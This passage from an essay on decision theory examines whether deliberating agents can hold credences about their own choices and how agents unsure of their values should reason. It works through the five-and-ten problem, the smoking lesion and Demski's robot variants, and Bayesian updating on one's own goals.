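The critics mostly accept that betting rates can't measure an agent's credences about which option she will choose (her option-credences), but they deny that this tells us anything about probabilities. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars from a bet on it, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake trying to. A bet that changes an event's probability can't measure what that probability was before. James Joyce made a similar reply to Levi in 2002, arguing that option-credences are difficult to measure but not incoherent. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes his reply at length.

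Rabinowicz also describes a way to measure option-credences that need not affect the choice. The agent agrees on a price for a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the $10, and the other party then decides whether the agent must buy or sell the ticket. If the agent has no idea whether it will be buying or selling, the agreement gives it no extra reason to take either note. Suppose it thinks it is 90% likely to take the $10. At a price of 90 cents, it expects to break even whether it buys or sells. At 80 cents, it expects to gain 10 cents if it buys and lose 10 cents if it sells, so an agent that guards against the worse case refuses. It accepts only at 90 cents, which reveals its option-credence. People rarely know so little about what the other party will want, and Rabinowicz admits that nobody could measure many option-credences this way.

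### Whether option-credences do any work

Spohn also gives a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. To choose, an agent needs to know what each option leads to and how much it wants the result. The $10 note is worth $10 whether the agent thinks it is 1% or 99% likely to take it. Option-credences don't affect how the options compare, so Spohn sees no point in supposing that the agent has them.

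Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. The five-and-ten reasoner makes a close variant of this mistake when it uses a belief about how it chooses to infer "I should take the $5" from "I take the $5".

The last section's problem of dividing by zero is no reason to give up option-credences. An agent without them assigns no probability to taking the $10, not even zero, so it avoids dividing by zero. But it then needs another source for the probability of getting $10 if it takes the $10. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by the formula. This solves the problem whether or not the agent has option-credences.

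Rabinowicz replies to Spohn that an agent shouldn't discard a belief just because the belief is useless. If the agent had good evidence yesterday that it would take the $10, it still has that evidence when it starts to deliberate. He adds that option-credences can be useful, since an agent can save time by not examining an unattractive option it thinks it is unlikely to choose. But this shortcut is risky for the five-and-ten agent. If it wrongly expects the $10 to pay nothing, it will think it is unlikely to take the $10, and so will never examine the note closely enough to correct the mistake.

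Option-credences matter more when the payoffs depend on what the agent is likely to do. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city Death predicted he would choose. The more the man inclines towards one city, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better the other city looks. To work out what each journey would bring about, he needs to know how likely Death is to be in each city, which depends on how likely he thinks he is to go there.

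Brian Skyrms (1990) built a theory of deliberation on this kind of feedback, and Hájek cites the theory as a use for option-credences. The agent starts undecided, works out what each option is worth, raises the probability of any option worth more than its current mixture of options, and repeats the process. With the two notes and a starting probability of 50% each, the mixture is worth $7.50, so the agent keeps raising the probability of taking the $10 until it is virtually 1. The option-credences here only record how far the deliberation has got, because the notes are worth the same throughout. Spohn's argument works for the two notes, but not for the man in Damascus if he reasons in this way.

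An agent's other beliefs can also determine its option-credence. Suppose the agent believes that a predictor is right 90% of the time whether the agent takes the $5 or the $10, and that each of the two possible predictions is correct 90% of the time. Rabinowicz's equations derive the agent's option-credence from these four figures, and the only solution is 50%. Levi accepts that his thesis conflicts with cases like this. He says that Newcomb's problem, where decision theories disagree about how to respond to a predictor, is not a proper decision problem.

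The thesis also applies to choices that don't involve a predictor. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gave to her worrying would also be his probability of going to Iraq. So the strong version would rule out his estimating how likely she is to worry until he has decided.

Game theorists would have to change an assumption too. Aumann's theorem, discussed in the last section, assumes common knowledge of rationality, which implies that each player knows she is rational. If she can also work out what a rational player would do, she knows what she will do. Rabinowicz, drawing on Frederic Schick, suggests that for most purposes each player only needs to believe that the *other* players are rational, that they believe the same of the others, and so on. A player who moves only once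 can then choose without any belief about her own rationality.

This is harder in a game like Ann's and Bob's, where Ann's first choice depends on what she will do at her second turn. But Levi's thesis covers only the choice an agent is making now, so Ann can still predict her later move. An agent facing the two notes doesn't need to make such a prediction. It only has to know what the notes are worth and take the larger sum, which it can do without using "I maximise money" as a premise.

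### What deliberation does crowd out

The strong version has the odd consequence that a regular customer can't have a probability for what she will order, even though a waiter who knows her may be 80% sure that she will order the red wine. Hájek asks why she should be the one exception, since she knows her own habits at least as well as the waiter does and can also feel which way she is inclined.

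Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that gaps of this kind are common when people change their minds. (The title refers to Hájek's name for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) In their example, Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking about it. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, but she hasn't reached a new figure. Deliberation about what to do is likewise an unfinished change of mind. One could insist that she keeps the old figure until she replaces it, and that the customer does the same. Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about whether to call such a figure a credence.

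They also find a deeper reason for the thesis in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran's book on self-knowledge. If somebody asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain today, you try to remember. If they ask whether you believe that it is raining now, you consider the weather, not your state of mind. Moran calls the first kind of question theoretical, because you answer it by finding out a fact about yourself, and the second deliberative, because you answer it by making up your mind. Likewise, when you are free to choose, you normally know what you are about to do because you have decided to do it.

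Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest house owner who asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. The second question only repeats the first. The guest could treat it as a question about his habits, but his habits don't settle what to have for breakfast.

So a deliberating agent can't get an option-credence from evidence about how it usually behaves, but can get one from the deliberation itself. If the guest has almost decided on toast, he may be almost certain that he will order it. Joyce similarly holds that an intention involves a belief about what one will decide, and that this belief makes itself true. The belief grows stronger as the agent finds reasons for the act, and a deliberating agent may ignore any earlier evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi largely agree, because Levi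 denies only that the agent can predict its choice from ordinary evidence.

The fact that a belief makes itself true does not alone explain why the earlier evidence is irrelevant. Liu and Price compare such a belief to a coin with the sentence "This face has come up" on each side. The visible sentence is always true after the toss, but before the toss we can still use evidence about how the coin will land. They think choosing is different because the agent has stopped trying to discover what it will do and is deciding it.

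Whether this applies to every agent depends on what counts as an agent. Liu and Price have in mind agents that take responsibility for what they do and believe. If a phone predicts its owner's breakfast order while he is still deciding, they don't count the phone as part of the agent. They also allow that some systems could consider evidence about their own choice while making it. Program A in the second section does this, because it chooses its output by searching for proofs about that output, and as a result it takes the $5. For a program, then, the thesis seems more useful as advice to the designer than as a fact about deliberation. The advice would be to let the program conclude "I will take the $10" from comparing the notes, and to prevent it from inferring what the notes are worth from a belief about how it chooses.

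### A commitment instead of a forecast

"I maximise money" can also express a commitment, and failing to keep a commitment is a different kind of mistake from describing oneself wrongly. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the list says butter but the man buys margarine. If the detective writes "butter", he should correct his record. But the man can't correct his own mistake by changing his list, because the mistake is in what he did.

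An intention is like the shopping list. If an agent intends to take the larger sum but takes the $5, its mistake is in the act. The faulty reasoner assumes that the act was right and changes its view of how much money each option offers. The objector also doesn't treat the act as a mistake, but changes the agent's description of itself, as the detective would correct his record. If the agent's claim that it maximises money is read as a commitment, taking the $5 may be a lapse that doesn't refute the claim.

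The shopper can depart from the list without making a mistake, for example by choosing margarine after seeing that the butter has gone off. Similarly, an agent that deliberately leaves the $10 for a poorer friend hasn't made a mistake, but it has shown that it wants something besides money.

However, an agent can make a commitment and still fail to keep it. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he comes near the gaming table again, he finds that his earlier resolution doesn't hold him back. It is now a fact about his past, and he has to make it again if he is to stop.

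Moran uses the gambler to show what goes wrong when people take a purely theoretical view of themselves. The gambler could treat his resolution not to gamble as evidence about what he will do. If it seems strong, he may relax, and if it seems weak, he may expect to gamble and use that as an excuse. Neither prediction settles whether he should gamble tonight, and the resolution's strength depends partly on whether he still stands by it. An agent that relies on "I maximise money" to guarantee that its choice is right, instead of comparing its options, resembles the gambler who relaxes.

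A poor record of keeping resolutions makes the problem harder. Katia Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* discusses Berislav Marušić's example of someone who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions and is thinking of running a marathon. Believing that she will keep up the training goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Yet if she never resolves to do anything difficult, her life will be much worse.

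Vavova compares two runners who each have a 30% chance of running a race. The first may give up training, while the second always trains but needs to win a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but only the first runner can improve her chances by deciding to train. If she treats giving up as a matter of luck, like losing the lottery, she is wrong about what she controls and may cause the failure she predicts.

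On Vavova's view, the runner can still use her record to plan, just as smokers who know how hard it is to quit can arrange support and avoid starting the attempt at a stressful time. This seems right, but some of her other decisions need a forecast. If she has to decide today whether to buy a non-refundable flight to the race, she should give the 30% a lot of weight, unless she has evidence that this time is different.

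### Learning about oneself as one learns about others

Other philosophers doubt that people have a special way of knowing their own minds. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that we find out about ourselves much as we find out about other people, by noticing what we say and do. He thought we know ourselves better mainly because we have more evidence. On this view, someone who says "I maximise money" is reporting what he has observed about himself, as Anscombe's detective reports what he has observed about the man he follows.

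Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), extends this view to decisions. He argues that we have no direct access to our own judgements and decisions. We learn of them by interpreting evidence such as our behaviour, our circumstances, and the words and images that go through our heads, using the same mental faculty that we use to understand others. When a person silently says "I'll take the $10", she has to interpret these words as a decision, and she could be mistaken. If Carruthers is right, experiments on introspection bear on how often people are wrong about what they have decided.

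Quassim Cassam objects in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) that Moran's method is unreliable for some facts about ourselves. He distinguishes trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, from substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing whether you are generous or what you really value. He thinks people get substantial self-knowledge mostly by inference from evidence, often with some effort. Considering what you have reason to want tells you what you do want only if your wants follow your reasons, and often they don't. Someone might conclude after careful thought that money ought to matter to them, yet keep passing up chances to get more of it.

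This objection is strong against "I am a money-maximiser" but weaker against "I am going to take the $10". An agent can normally make the second claim true by deciding to take the $10, but it can't make the first true that way, because the first also covers its past choices and choices in situations it has never faced. The commenter's empirical objection to step 3 therefore still holds for the general claim, even if Moran is right about how we know what we are about to do.

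If Carruthers is right, the agent's knowledge of what it is about to do is also open to doubt. But this doesn't help the five-and-ten reasoner, which needs to be certain that it maximises money. And an agent that learns what it has decided by interpreting itself still has to make the decision.

### How many lapses a commitment can survive

If an agent could call every $5 choice a lapse, nothing it did would count against its commitment to maximising money. "I maximise money" would then be as uninformative about the agent as it was when we read it as a definition. We need some way to tell a lapse from a different aim, and we can often use what the agent does next. A shopper who bought margarine by mistake goes back for the butter when he notices. An agent that took the $5 by mistake might put it back, or check the notes more carefully next time. If it notices and does nothing, it probably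 didn't want the larger sum very much.

A lapse also counts for more when the commitment is easy to keep. Taking the larger of two notes is easy, so in the first section's invented figures a money-maximiser hardly ever takes the wrong one. If we ignore fake notes, one $5 choice lowers the onlooker's confidence that the agent is a money-maximiser from 99% to about 17%, and a second in a row lowers it to about 0.04%.

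Training for a marathon is much harder. Suppose that a committed runner misses 30% of her sessions and an uncommitted one misses 70%. An onlooker who starts out 99% sure that a runner is committed should still think she probably is after she misses five sessions in a row, but not after six. With these figures, each session she attends cancels out one she misses. The calculation treats the sessions as independent, so six sessions missed because of one bout of flu should count for much less.

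However many sessions the runner has missed, she can resolve again tomorrow to train, though her record is evidence about how committed she has been and what she is likely to do. Likewise, an agent that has taken the $5 every day for a month can still take the $10 today, though it should stop claiming that it always takes the larger sum.

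## Choosing when unsure of one's own values

An agent that has taken the $5 every day for a month has some reason to wonder what it wants, but it still has to choose again tomorrow. Decision theory can guide such an agent, because a rule for choosing can use the agent's values even when the agent is mistaken about them. This becomes difficult when the choice is evidence about those values.

### What the theory uses and what the agent knows

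In standard expected-utility theory, the rational choice is the available option with the highest expected utility, calculated from the agent's probabilities and utilities (numbers for how much it wants each outcome). The calculation doesn't require the agent to have correct beliefs about its probabilities, utilities or options. A program that values only money can take the $10 without having any idea what it values.

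People are often wrong about their own probabilities, values and options. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, point out that nobody can feel the difference between a probability of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. People also think they want to lose weight more than they want a snack, and then eat another cookie. Options can be just as uncertain. In one of their examples, John wrongly thinks that picking up $100 from the pavement is an option, but when he bends down, his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital.

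An agent like this may not be able to tell what the theory advises. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the advice can also be bad. Suppose Jane's probability for rain is 50%, but she is only 50% sure that this is her probability. Somebody offers her a bet that pays her $2 if her probability for rain is anything other than 50% and costs her $1 if it is 50%. She expects to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she accepts, and loses $1. Losing a bet on the rain would have been bad luck, but anyone with Jane's probabilities would lose this bet.

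A pair of bets can guarantee that she loses money, whatever her probabilities are. Suppose her probability for rain is either 60% or 40%, and she thinks each equally likely. One ticket pays $1 if it rains and her probability is 40%. The other pays $1 if it stays dry and her probability is 60%. Each costs 25 cents. If her probability is 60%, she values the first ticket at 30 cents and the second at 20 cents, so she buys only the first, which can't win because her probability isn't 40%. If her probability is 40%, she buys only the second, which can't win either, so she loses 25 cents in both cases.

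Isaacs and Levinstein's remedy is a "self-confident" decision rule, which uses the probabilities that the agent would have if it learned its actual probabilities, utilities and options. The agent doesn't have to learn them, because they are already inputs to the rule. A designer who can't make a robot certain of its own values can therefore still make it choose as if it were certain, and its choices will never rest on a mistake about those values. If the agent's act is no evidence about the state of the world, a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 implies that the agent should expect to choose at least as well with these better-informed probabilities as with its own.

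This can change what an agent should do. In an example of Andy Egan's, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that he values the result at 10 if he survives and −100 if he is a psychopath and dies. He thinks there is a 5% chance that he is one, and pressing the button won't make him one, so he expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 from pressing it. But Paul isn't sure that he prefers a world without psychopaths, and he believes that 40% of the people with this preference are psychopaths. If he does have it, the self-confident rule uses 40% instead of 5%, and the value of pressing falls to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. Paul can work out that he shouldn't press even if he doesn't know what he prefers. If he would rather kill all psychopaths, he is too likely to be one, and if he would rather let them live, he has no reason to press.

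The self-confident rule has the unattractive consequence that an agent who follows it would bet her life to win a nickel that her values are what they are, even if she expected to lose. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that anyone unsure of their own values sometimes acts for reasons they can't see. That is true, but acting for an unknown reason seems less bad than doing something you expect to kill you. The rule is easier to accept as advice to someone designing an agent than as advice to the agent.

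If an agent values only money, the rule should assume that it wants money, but not that whatever it does will be the best way to get it. The second assumption would bring back the five-and-ten argument.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

In a standard example called the smoking lesion, a lesion causes cancer and separately causes a desire to smoke, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 people. Everybody with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does.

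| Group | People | People with the lesion | Probability of the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to smoke, and do | 180 | 162 | 90% |
| Want to smoke, but don't | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Don't want to smoke, but do | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Don't want to smoke, and don't | 720 | 18 | 2.5% |
| All smokers | 260 | 164 | 63% |
| All non-smokers | 740 | 36 | 5% |

Suppose an agent values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. Evidential decision theory ranks each option by what the agent would expect if it learned it had taken that option. Causal decision theory ranks each option by what the agent expects it to bring about, holding fixed whatever the option can't affect. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the difference to whether the states an agent considers should be probabilistically or causally independent of its act.

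An evidential agent that knows only the last two rows expects 10 − 63 = −53 from smoking and −5 from not smoking, so it doesn't smoke. For both options, a causal agent uses the share of all people who have the lesion, 20%. It expects 10 − 20 = −10 from smoking and −20 from not smoking, so it smokes. Nearly everyone thinks the causal agent is right, because giving up cigarettes can't remove a lesion.

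The tickle defence is an argument that evidential decision theory gives the same advice, because an agent that knows its own desires learns nothing more about their causes from its act. The "tickle" is the felt urge to smoke. An agent that notices this urge belongs in one of the first two rows, and its probability of having the lesion is 90% whether or not it smokes. It expects −80 from smoking and −90 from not smoking, so it smokes. Smokers as a group have the lesion more often only because more of them want to smoke.

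Ellery Eells developed the defence in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) so that it doesn't depend on a felt urge. He assumed that a lesion can affect a deliberate choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent knows these and its own decision rule, it learns nothing more about the lesion from the act.

In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, which discusses a book by Arif Ahmed, Schwarz examines the two assumptions behind the simple version. One is that the lesion works through desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a case where the lesion also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies, and Schwarz agrees, that the agent is then really choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the lesion.

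The other assumption, that agents know their desires, is harder to defend. David Lewis objected in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) that a theory of rational choice should also advise people who don't know their desires. The same objection applies to assuming that agents know their decision rule. If the lesion made people reason causally, and causal reasoners smoked more, an agent that knew its desires but not its rule could still learn something about the lesion from its choice. Some defenders answer that an agent who doesn't know its desires can't apply the theory. But Schwarz points out that the theory only requires the agent to choose the best act by its actual beliefs and desires, and an agent could do this reliably while knowing nothing about them.

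Eells gave a better reply in *Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation* (1984). Deliberation gives the agent evidence about itself before it acts. In the example, an agent that doesn't know whether it likes smoking makes a first calculation and gets −53 for smoking. An agent that slightly disliked smoking, valuing it at −1, would have got −64. So the first agent can infer from its result that it likes smoking. If that puts it in the first two rows, its second calculation gives −80 for smoking and −90 for not smoking, so it smokes.

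This works only if the agent can observe its own calculation. Ahmed suggests that it could instead learn about its desire by noticing that it is becoming confident that it will smoke. Schwarz objects that while the agent is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news, and once it is certain, it has already decided and the expected value of not smoking is undefined. Others had used mathematical models of deliberation to argue against the tickle defence, but Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that some forms of rational deliberation do remove the misleading correlation, though he calls his proposal modest.

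### Robots that cannot inspect their values

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) starts with a different objection to the original problem. (A steelman is the strongest version of an argument.) If everybody reasons evidentially, people with the lesion won't smoke either, so smoking can't be a sign of the lesion. The agent in the problem is therefore supposed to rely on a correlation that agents like it wouldn't produce.

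Schwarz suggests one way around this problem. He supposes that the gene causes such a strong desire to smoke that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. They smoke even if they reason evidentially. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke, and they avoid it because smoking would be evidence that they will get cancer. Smoking therefore remains correlated with the gene among evidential reasoners, and someone without the gene who would mildly enjoy a cigarette gives it up for no benefit. Schwarz thinks the case looks coherent, but he isn't fully convinced.

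Demski instead changes what the agents can know about themselves. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the cost. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not.

Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utility function to choose an act. The first module has all the information in the last paragraph, but it doesn't record which kind of robot it belongs to and has no access to the second module's calculations. This blocks Eells's reply, because the robot's utilities affect its choice but the robot can learn what they are only from that choice.

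A causal robot thinks it has a 50% chance of being destroyed whatever it does. If it is a smoke-lover, it expects 10 − 50 = −40 from smoking and −50 from not smoking, so it smokes. If it isn't, it expects −51 from smoking and −50 from not smoking, so it doesn't.

For evidential robots, the answer depends on what the other robots do. If every smoke-lover smoked, smoking would be a sign of certain destruction, so an evidential smoke-lover would stop. If both kinds smoked equally rarely, smoking would not be evidence of which kind a robot was, so the smoke-lover would start again. Demski therefore gives every robot a small chance of smoking at random and looks for smoking rates at which no robot has a reason to change. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 times as often as the others at these rates. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance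 of being a smoke-lover, and a smoke-lover expects 10 − 60 = −50 from smoking, the same as from not smoking.

So if the random rate is 1%, evidential smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. They miss a pleasure worth 10 on nearly every occasion, and the hunter destroys them anyway. The result changes if smoke-lovers make up more than 90% of the robots. At 95%, they smoke about 53% of the time by the commenter's formula.

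Demski thought at this point that the case called for causal decision theory. He granted that the robot is badly designed, but thought it a reasonable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values, and not an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robot has no earlier point of view that would remove the misleading evidence. A commenter suggested letting robots rewrite themselves as causal reasoners that can consult their true utility function. Demski replied that the robots that dislike smoking would refuse, since for all they know the new version would smoke. They would rather write their dislike of smoking into the new program, but doing so would itself be evidence of what they value.

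### The case against causal decision theory

Johannes Treutlein answered with different payoffs for the same kind of robot. A smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it, and −90 if it survives, because smoking makes it very ill later. The other robots get −100 from smoking in either case. Every robot gets 0 from not smoking, and no robot minds being destroyed.

A robot that isn't a smoke-lover would never smoke, so an evidential smoke-lover infers that if it smokes, it is a smoke-lover and the hunter is coming. It therefore expects 10 from smoking, and smokes. A causal smoke-lover keeps the probability of this at 50%, so it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 from smoking, and doesn't smoke. The evidential robot does better this time because the causal one ignores accurate information about itself.

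Another participant defended the causal robot by retelling the story with a magic sword. The sword helps good people do heroic things and makes evil people itch for life, and nobody is sure which kind they are. Someone who is secretly good but lives among mostly evil people seems right to leave the sword alone. A person who could introspect might notice a warm feeling at the thought of using the sword for good, and could then safely take it. The robots can't introspect like this. The warm feeling is a tickle in Eells's sense, and a causal reasoner who noticed it would take the sword too.

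Treutlein traced the fault to how the evidential robots calculate. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't one, it still values smoking at +10, although in that case it would value smoking at −1. He suggested that a robot unsure of its values should assess each possibility with the utilities it would have if that possibility were true. In Demski's original case, smoking is then worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and not smoking is worth −50. Both kinds of robot get the same figures, so they all smoke, and smoking is no evidence of which kind a robot is. Each smoke-lover gains 10 and each of the others loses 1.

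This is a natural way to choose when unsure of one's own values, but it has two problems. First, it stops the agent from acting on the values it really has, which is why half of the robots smoke when they would rather not. Second, it adds up utilities from different utility functions, which requires a common scale. The robots have one only because Demski set the value of destruction at −100 for all of them. An agent unsure whether it cares about money or friendship has no such fixed value.

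The self-confident rule does better in both stories. Given its actual utilities, a smoke-lover is certain to be on the hunter's list. It expects −90 from smoking and −100 from not smoking in Demski's version, and 10 and 0 in Treutlein's, so it smokes in both, while the other robots smoke in neither. The rule uses the information about the robot's values that the evidential robot gets from its act, but the act doesn't change the probability of destruction. The rule requires a designer who can connect the utility function to the robot's probabilities, which Demski's robots lack.

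Another reply to *Smoking Lesion Steelman* shows how easy it is to exaggerate what an act reveals. An agent can attempt a mission that pays 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with an even chance of either. For a cost of 10, it can first run a calculation that will change the chance of success to 1% or 99%. The commenter argued that an evidential agent might skip the calculation and try anyway, because agents normally try only after a favourable result, so trying would be evidence of a 99% chance of success. Demski answered that the agent knows it hasn't run the calculation, so its trying isn't evidence of that. It expects −450 from trying without calculating and 34.5 from calculating first. The commenter then accepted that the example depended on confusing two ways of describing the agent.

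### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision*, later added a test to bring the theory's advice closer to that of causal decision theory. The agent supposes that it has settled on an option, takes account of what that decision reveals, and then compares all its options again. The option is ratifiable if no other option now looks better. The test depends on separating the decision from the act. Once the agent supposes that it has decided to smoke, it already has the bad news, and actually smoking adds no more.

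In Demski's original case, smoking is a smoke-lover's only ratifiable option. The smoke-lover may think the hunter very likely to come if it supposes that it has settled on smoking, and feel safer if it supposes that it has settled on not smoking, but smoking is 10 better either way. With Treutlein's payoffs, both options are ratifiable. A smoke-lover that has settled on smoking knows that the hunter is coming and is glad to smoke, while one that has settled on not smoking thinks smoking too dangerous. The ratifiability test rules out some bad choices, but it can leave the agent with more than one option and no way to choose between them.

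It also catches the five-and-ten reasoner's mistake only if the reasoner has some doubt about itself. If an agent with modest doubts about itself supposes that it has settled on the $5, it still thinks the $10 note is almost certainly real, so the $5 isn't ratifiable. An agent with no such doubts concludes that the note is fake, which makes the $5 ratifiable. If it supposes instead that it has settled on the $10, that is ratifiable too. An agent with an unshakeable self-model can therefore ratify whatever option it considers, so the commenter's demand that the self-model stay open to revision matters here as well.

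Demski proved in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (2017) that evidential and causal decision theory agree when agents have enough self-knowledge. His agents know the probability with which they will take each option, and only these probabilities influence the act. The act therefore gives them no further evidence about whatever shaped the probabilities, so evidential and causal agents have the same stable choices. The agents don't need to know their own desires for this result to hold.

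This is a strong form of the tickle defence, but its drawback is that both agents then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski also became less optimistic about the wider lesson after a colleague pointed out that his framework can't represent a puzzle called XOR blackmail. In this puzzle, an accurate predictor sends a letter demanding money if either the agent's house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both. Paying after receiving the letter is evidence that the house has no termites, but it doesn't affect whether there are any.

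### Acting for the sake of the evidence

Psychologists call choosing an act partly because of what it would show about oneself self-signalling. It is a mistake to do this to get better news about a fact that is already settled. The smoke-lover that doesn't smoke gives up 10 and remains on the hunter's list. Even a robot that would hate to be a smoke-lover gains nothing by not smoking, because that doesn't change whether it is one.

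The information a choice reveals can still be useful. Treutlein's smoke-lover needs to know what it values before it can tell whether smoking is worth it. This gives the agent a reason to use the information while deciding, by observing its first calculation if it can, but doesn't make the act itself more valuable.

What an agent learns about its values can also improve its later decisions. Suppose it faces 100 choices between keeping the larger sum and leaving it for a friend, and has no idea which it prefers. Each choice is worth 1 if it matches the agent's preference and nothing otherwise. If the agent commits today to one rule for all 100 choices, it expects 50. If it can instead reliably learn its preference from the first choice, it can expect 99 from the rest. Both evidential and causal decision theory count this gain, because making the first choice causes the later ones to be better.

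The trial works only if the agent makes the first choice as it ordinarily would. If it leaves the money for its friend because it would like to find out that it is generous, it learns mainly that it would like to be generous. Demski's robot example shows how much less informative choices made for this kind of reason can be. With causal robots that choose at random 1% of the time, seeing a robot smoke should raise an onlooker's probability that it is a smoke-lover from 50% to 99%. With evidential robots, which avoid smoking because of what it would reveal, seeing one smoke raises that probability only to about 60%, and the onlooker learns almost nothing from seeing one not smoke.

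## What an agent's choices can show about its goals

Demski's story has only two kinds of robot and specifies how often each kind smokes, so an onlooker can work out how likely a smoking robot is to be a smoke-lover. An agent that wonders what it wants has to list the possible goals itself. It can then treat "I maximise money" as one hypothesis among several and update their probabilities as it observes its own choices.

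### Treating the self-model as a hypothesis

Suppose an agent takes one of the two notes and pays it into the bank without a second look. The bank statement shows a deposit of $5. The agent has three hypotheses about itself, with invented figures:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of taking the $5 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I maximise money and slip 1% of the time | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
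| I choose at random | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.30 |
| I maximise money but have misread the notes | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.60 |

By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of taking the $5 if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the total, 0.084. The hypothesis it first thought most likely falls from 90% to 11%. But an agent that misreads the notes is still trying to get the most money, so the first and third rows both count as maximising money. Their combined probability is 70%, so the agent should conclude that it probably maximises money.

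The onlooker in the first section saw a similar choice and ended up 82% sure that the agent was not a money-maximiser. The main difference is that the onlooker allowed for slips and fake notes but not for misreading. So what an agent can learn from a choice depends on which explanations it has thought of.

Using "I maximise money" as a premise means giving the first hypothesis a starting probability of 1 and the others zero. The calculation then becomes 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, so the agent concludes that it chose the $5 by mistake. It would conclude the same after a thousand $5 choices in a row.

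An agent that is almost, but not completely, certain that it maximises money can change its mind after a few choices. Suppose it gives odds of a million to one that it maximises money with occasional slips, and otherwise thinks it chooses at random. A random chooser is 50 times as likely to take the $5 as a maximiser that occasionally slips, so each $5 choice divides the odds by 50. After four such choices, the agent should think it more likely that it chooses at random.

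### Values, beliefs and competence

Suppose that the agent in the table takes the $5 again the next day, and that if it misreads the notes, it misreads them the same way every time. The probability that it misreads the notes rises to 80%, and the probability that it maximises money rises with it, from 70% to 80%. More $5 choices therefore make the agent more confident that it maximises money.

This looks absurd because the table leaves out the obvious possibility that the agent prefers the $5. If the agent adds this hypothesis with a starting probability of 1%, its conclusions become more modest, but it still can't learn from its choices which explanation is right. An agent that prefers the $5 and one that misreads the notes both take the $5 every time. So misreading stays five times as likely as preferring the $5, as it was at the start, however often the agent takes the $5.

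A choice depends on what the agent wants, what it believes about its options, and how reliably it acts on those wants and beliefs, so the choice tests all three together. In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong with the theory, the instruments or another assumption, but not which one.

The agent can distinguish between the explanations with another kind of evidence. If it finds a recording of itself reading both notes aloud correctly before choosing, it can rule out misreading. In the original table, that leaves a 26% probability that it maximises money and slipped, and a 74% probability that it chose at random, so the verdict changes even though the agent has made no more choices. An offer to swap the notes would help to distinguish a slip from a preference, since an agent usually corrects a slip that it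 notices.

### Choices that separate rival goals

Some choices are much more informative than others. Nate Soares illustrates this with a story about a robot that always picks whatever brings it the most stamps. Some philosophers name it the stamp collector, then discover that it only has a model of the world inside its head. They decide that it can't really be after stamps and must be trying to raise the stamp counter in its memory.

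A robot that wants stamps and a robot that wants a high counter act the same way whenever a new stamp also raises the counter, so watching the robot collect more stamps can't show which it wants. Someone then offers it a choice between one stamp and an increase of ten in the counter with no stamp. The robot takes the stamp. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand and the robot picks the option it wants less 1% of the time, this one choice makes it 99% likely that the robot wants stamps.

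The robot has to understand the offer. A robot that cared only about its counter would also take the stamp if it thought that nobody could change the counter. So the philosophers would need separate evidence of what the robot expected to happen.

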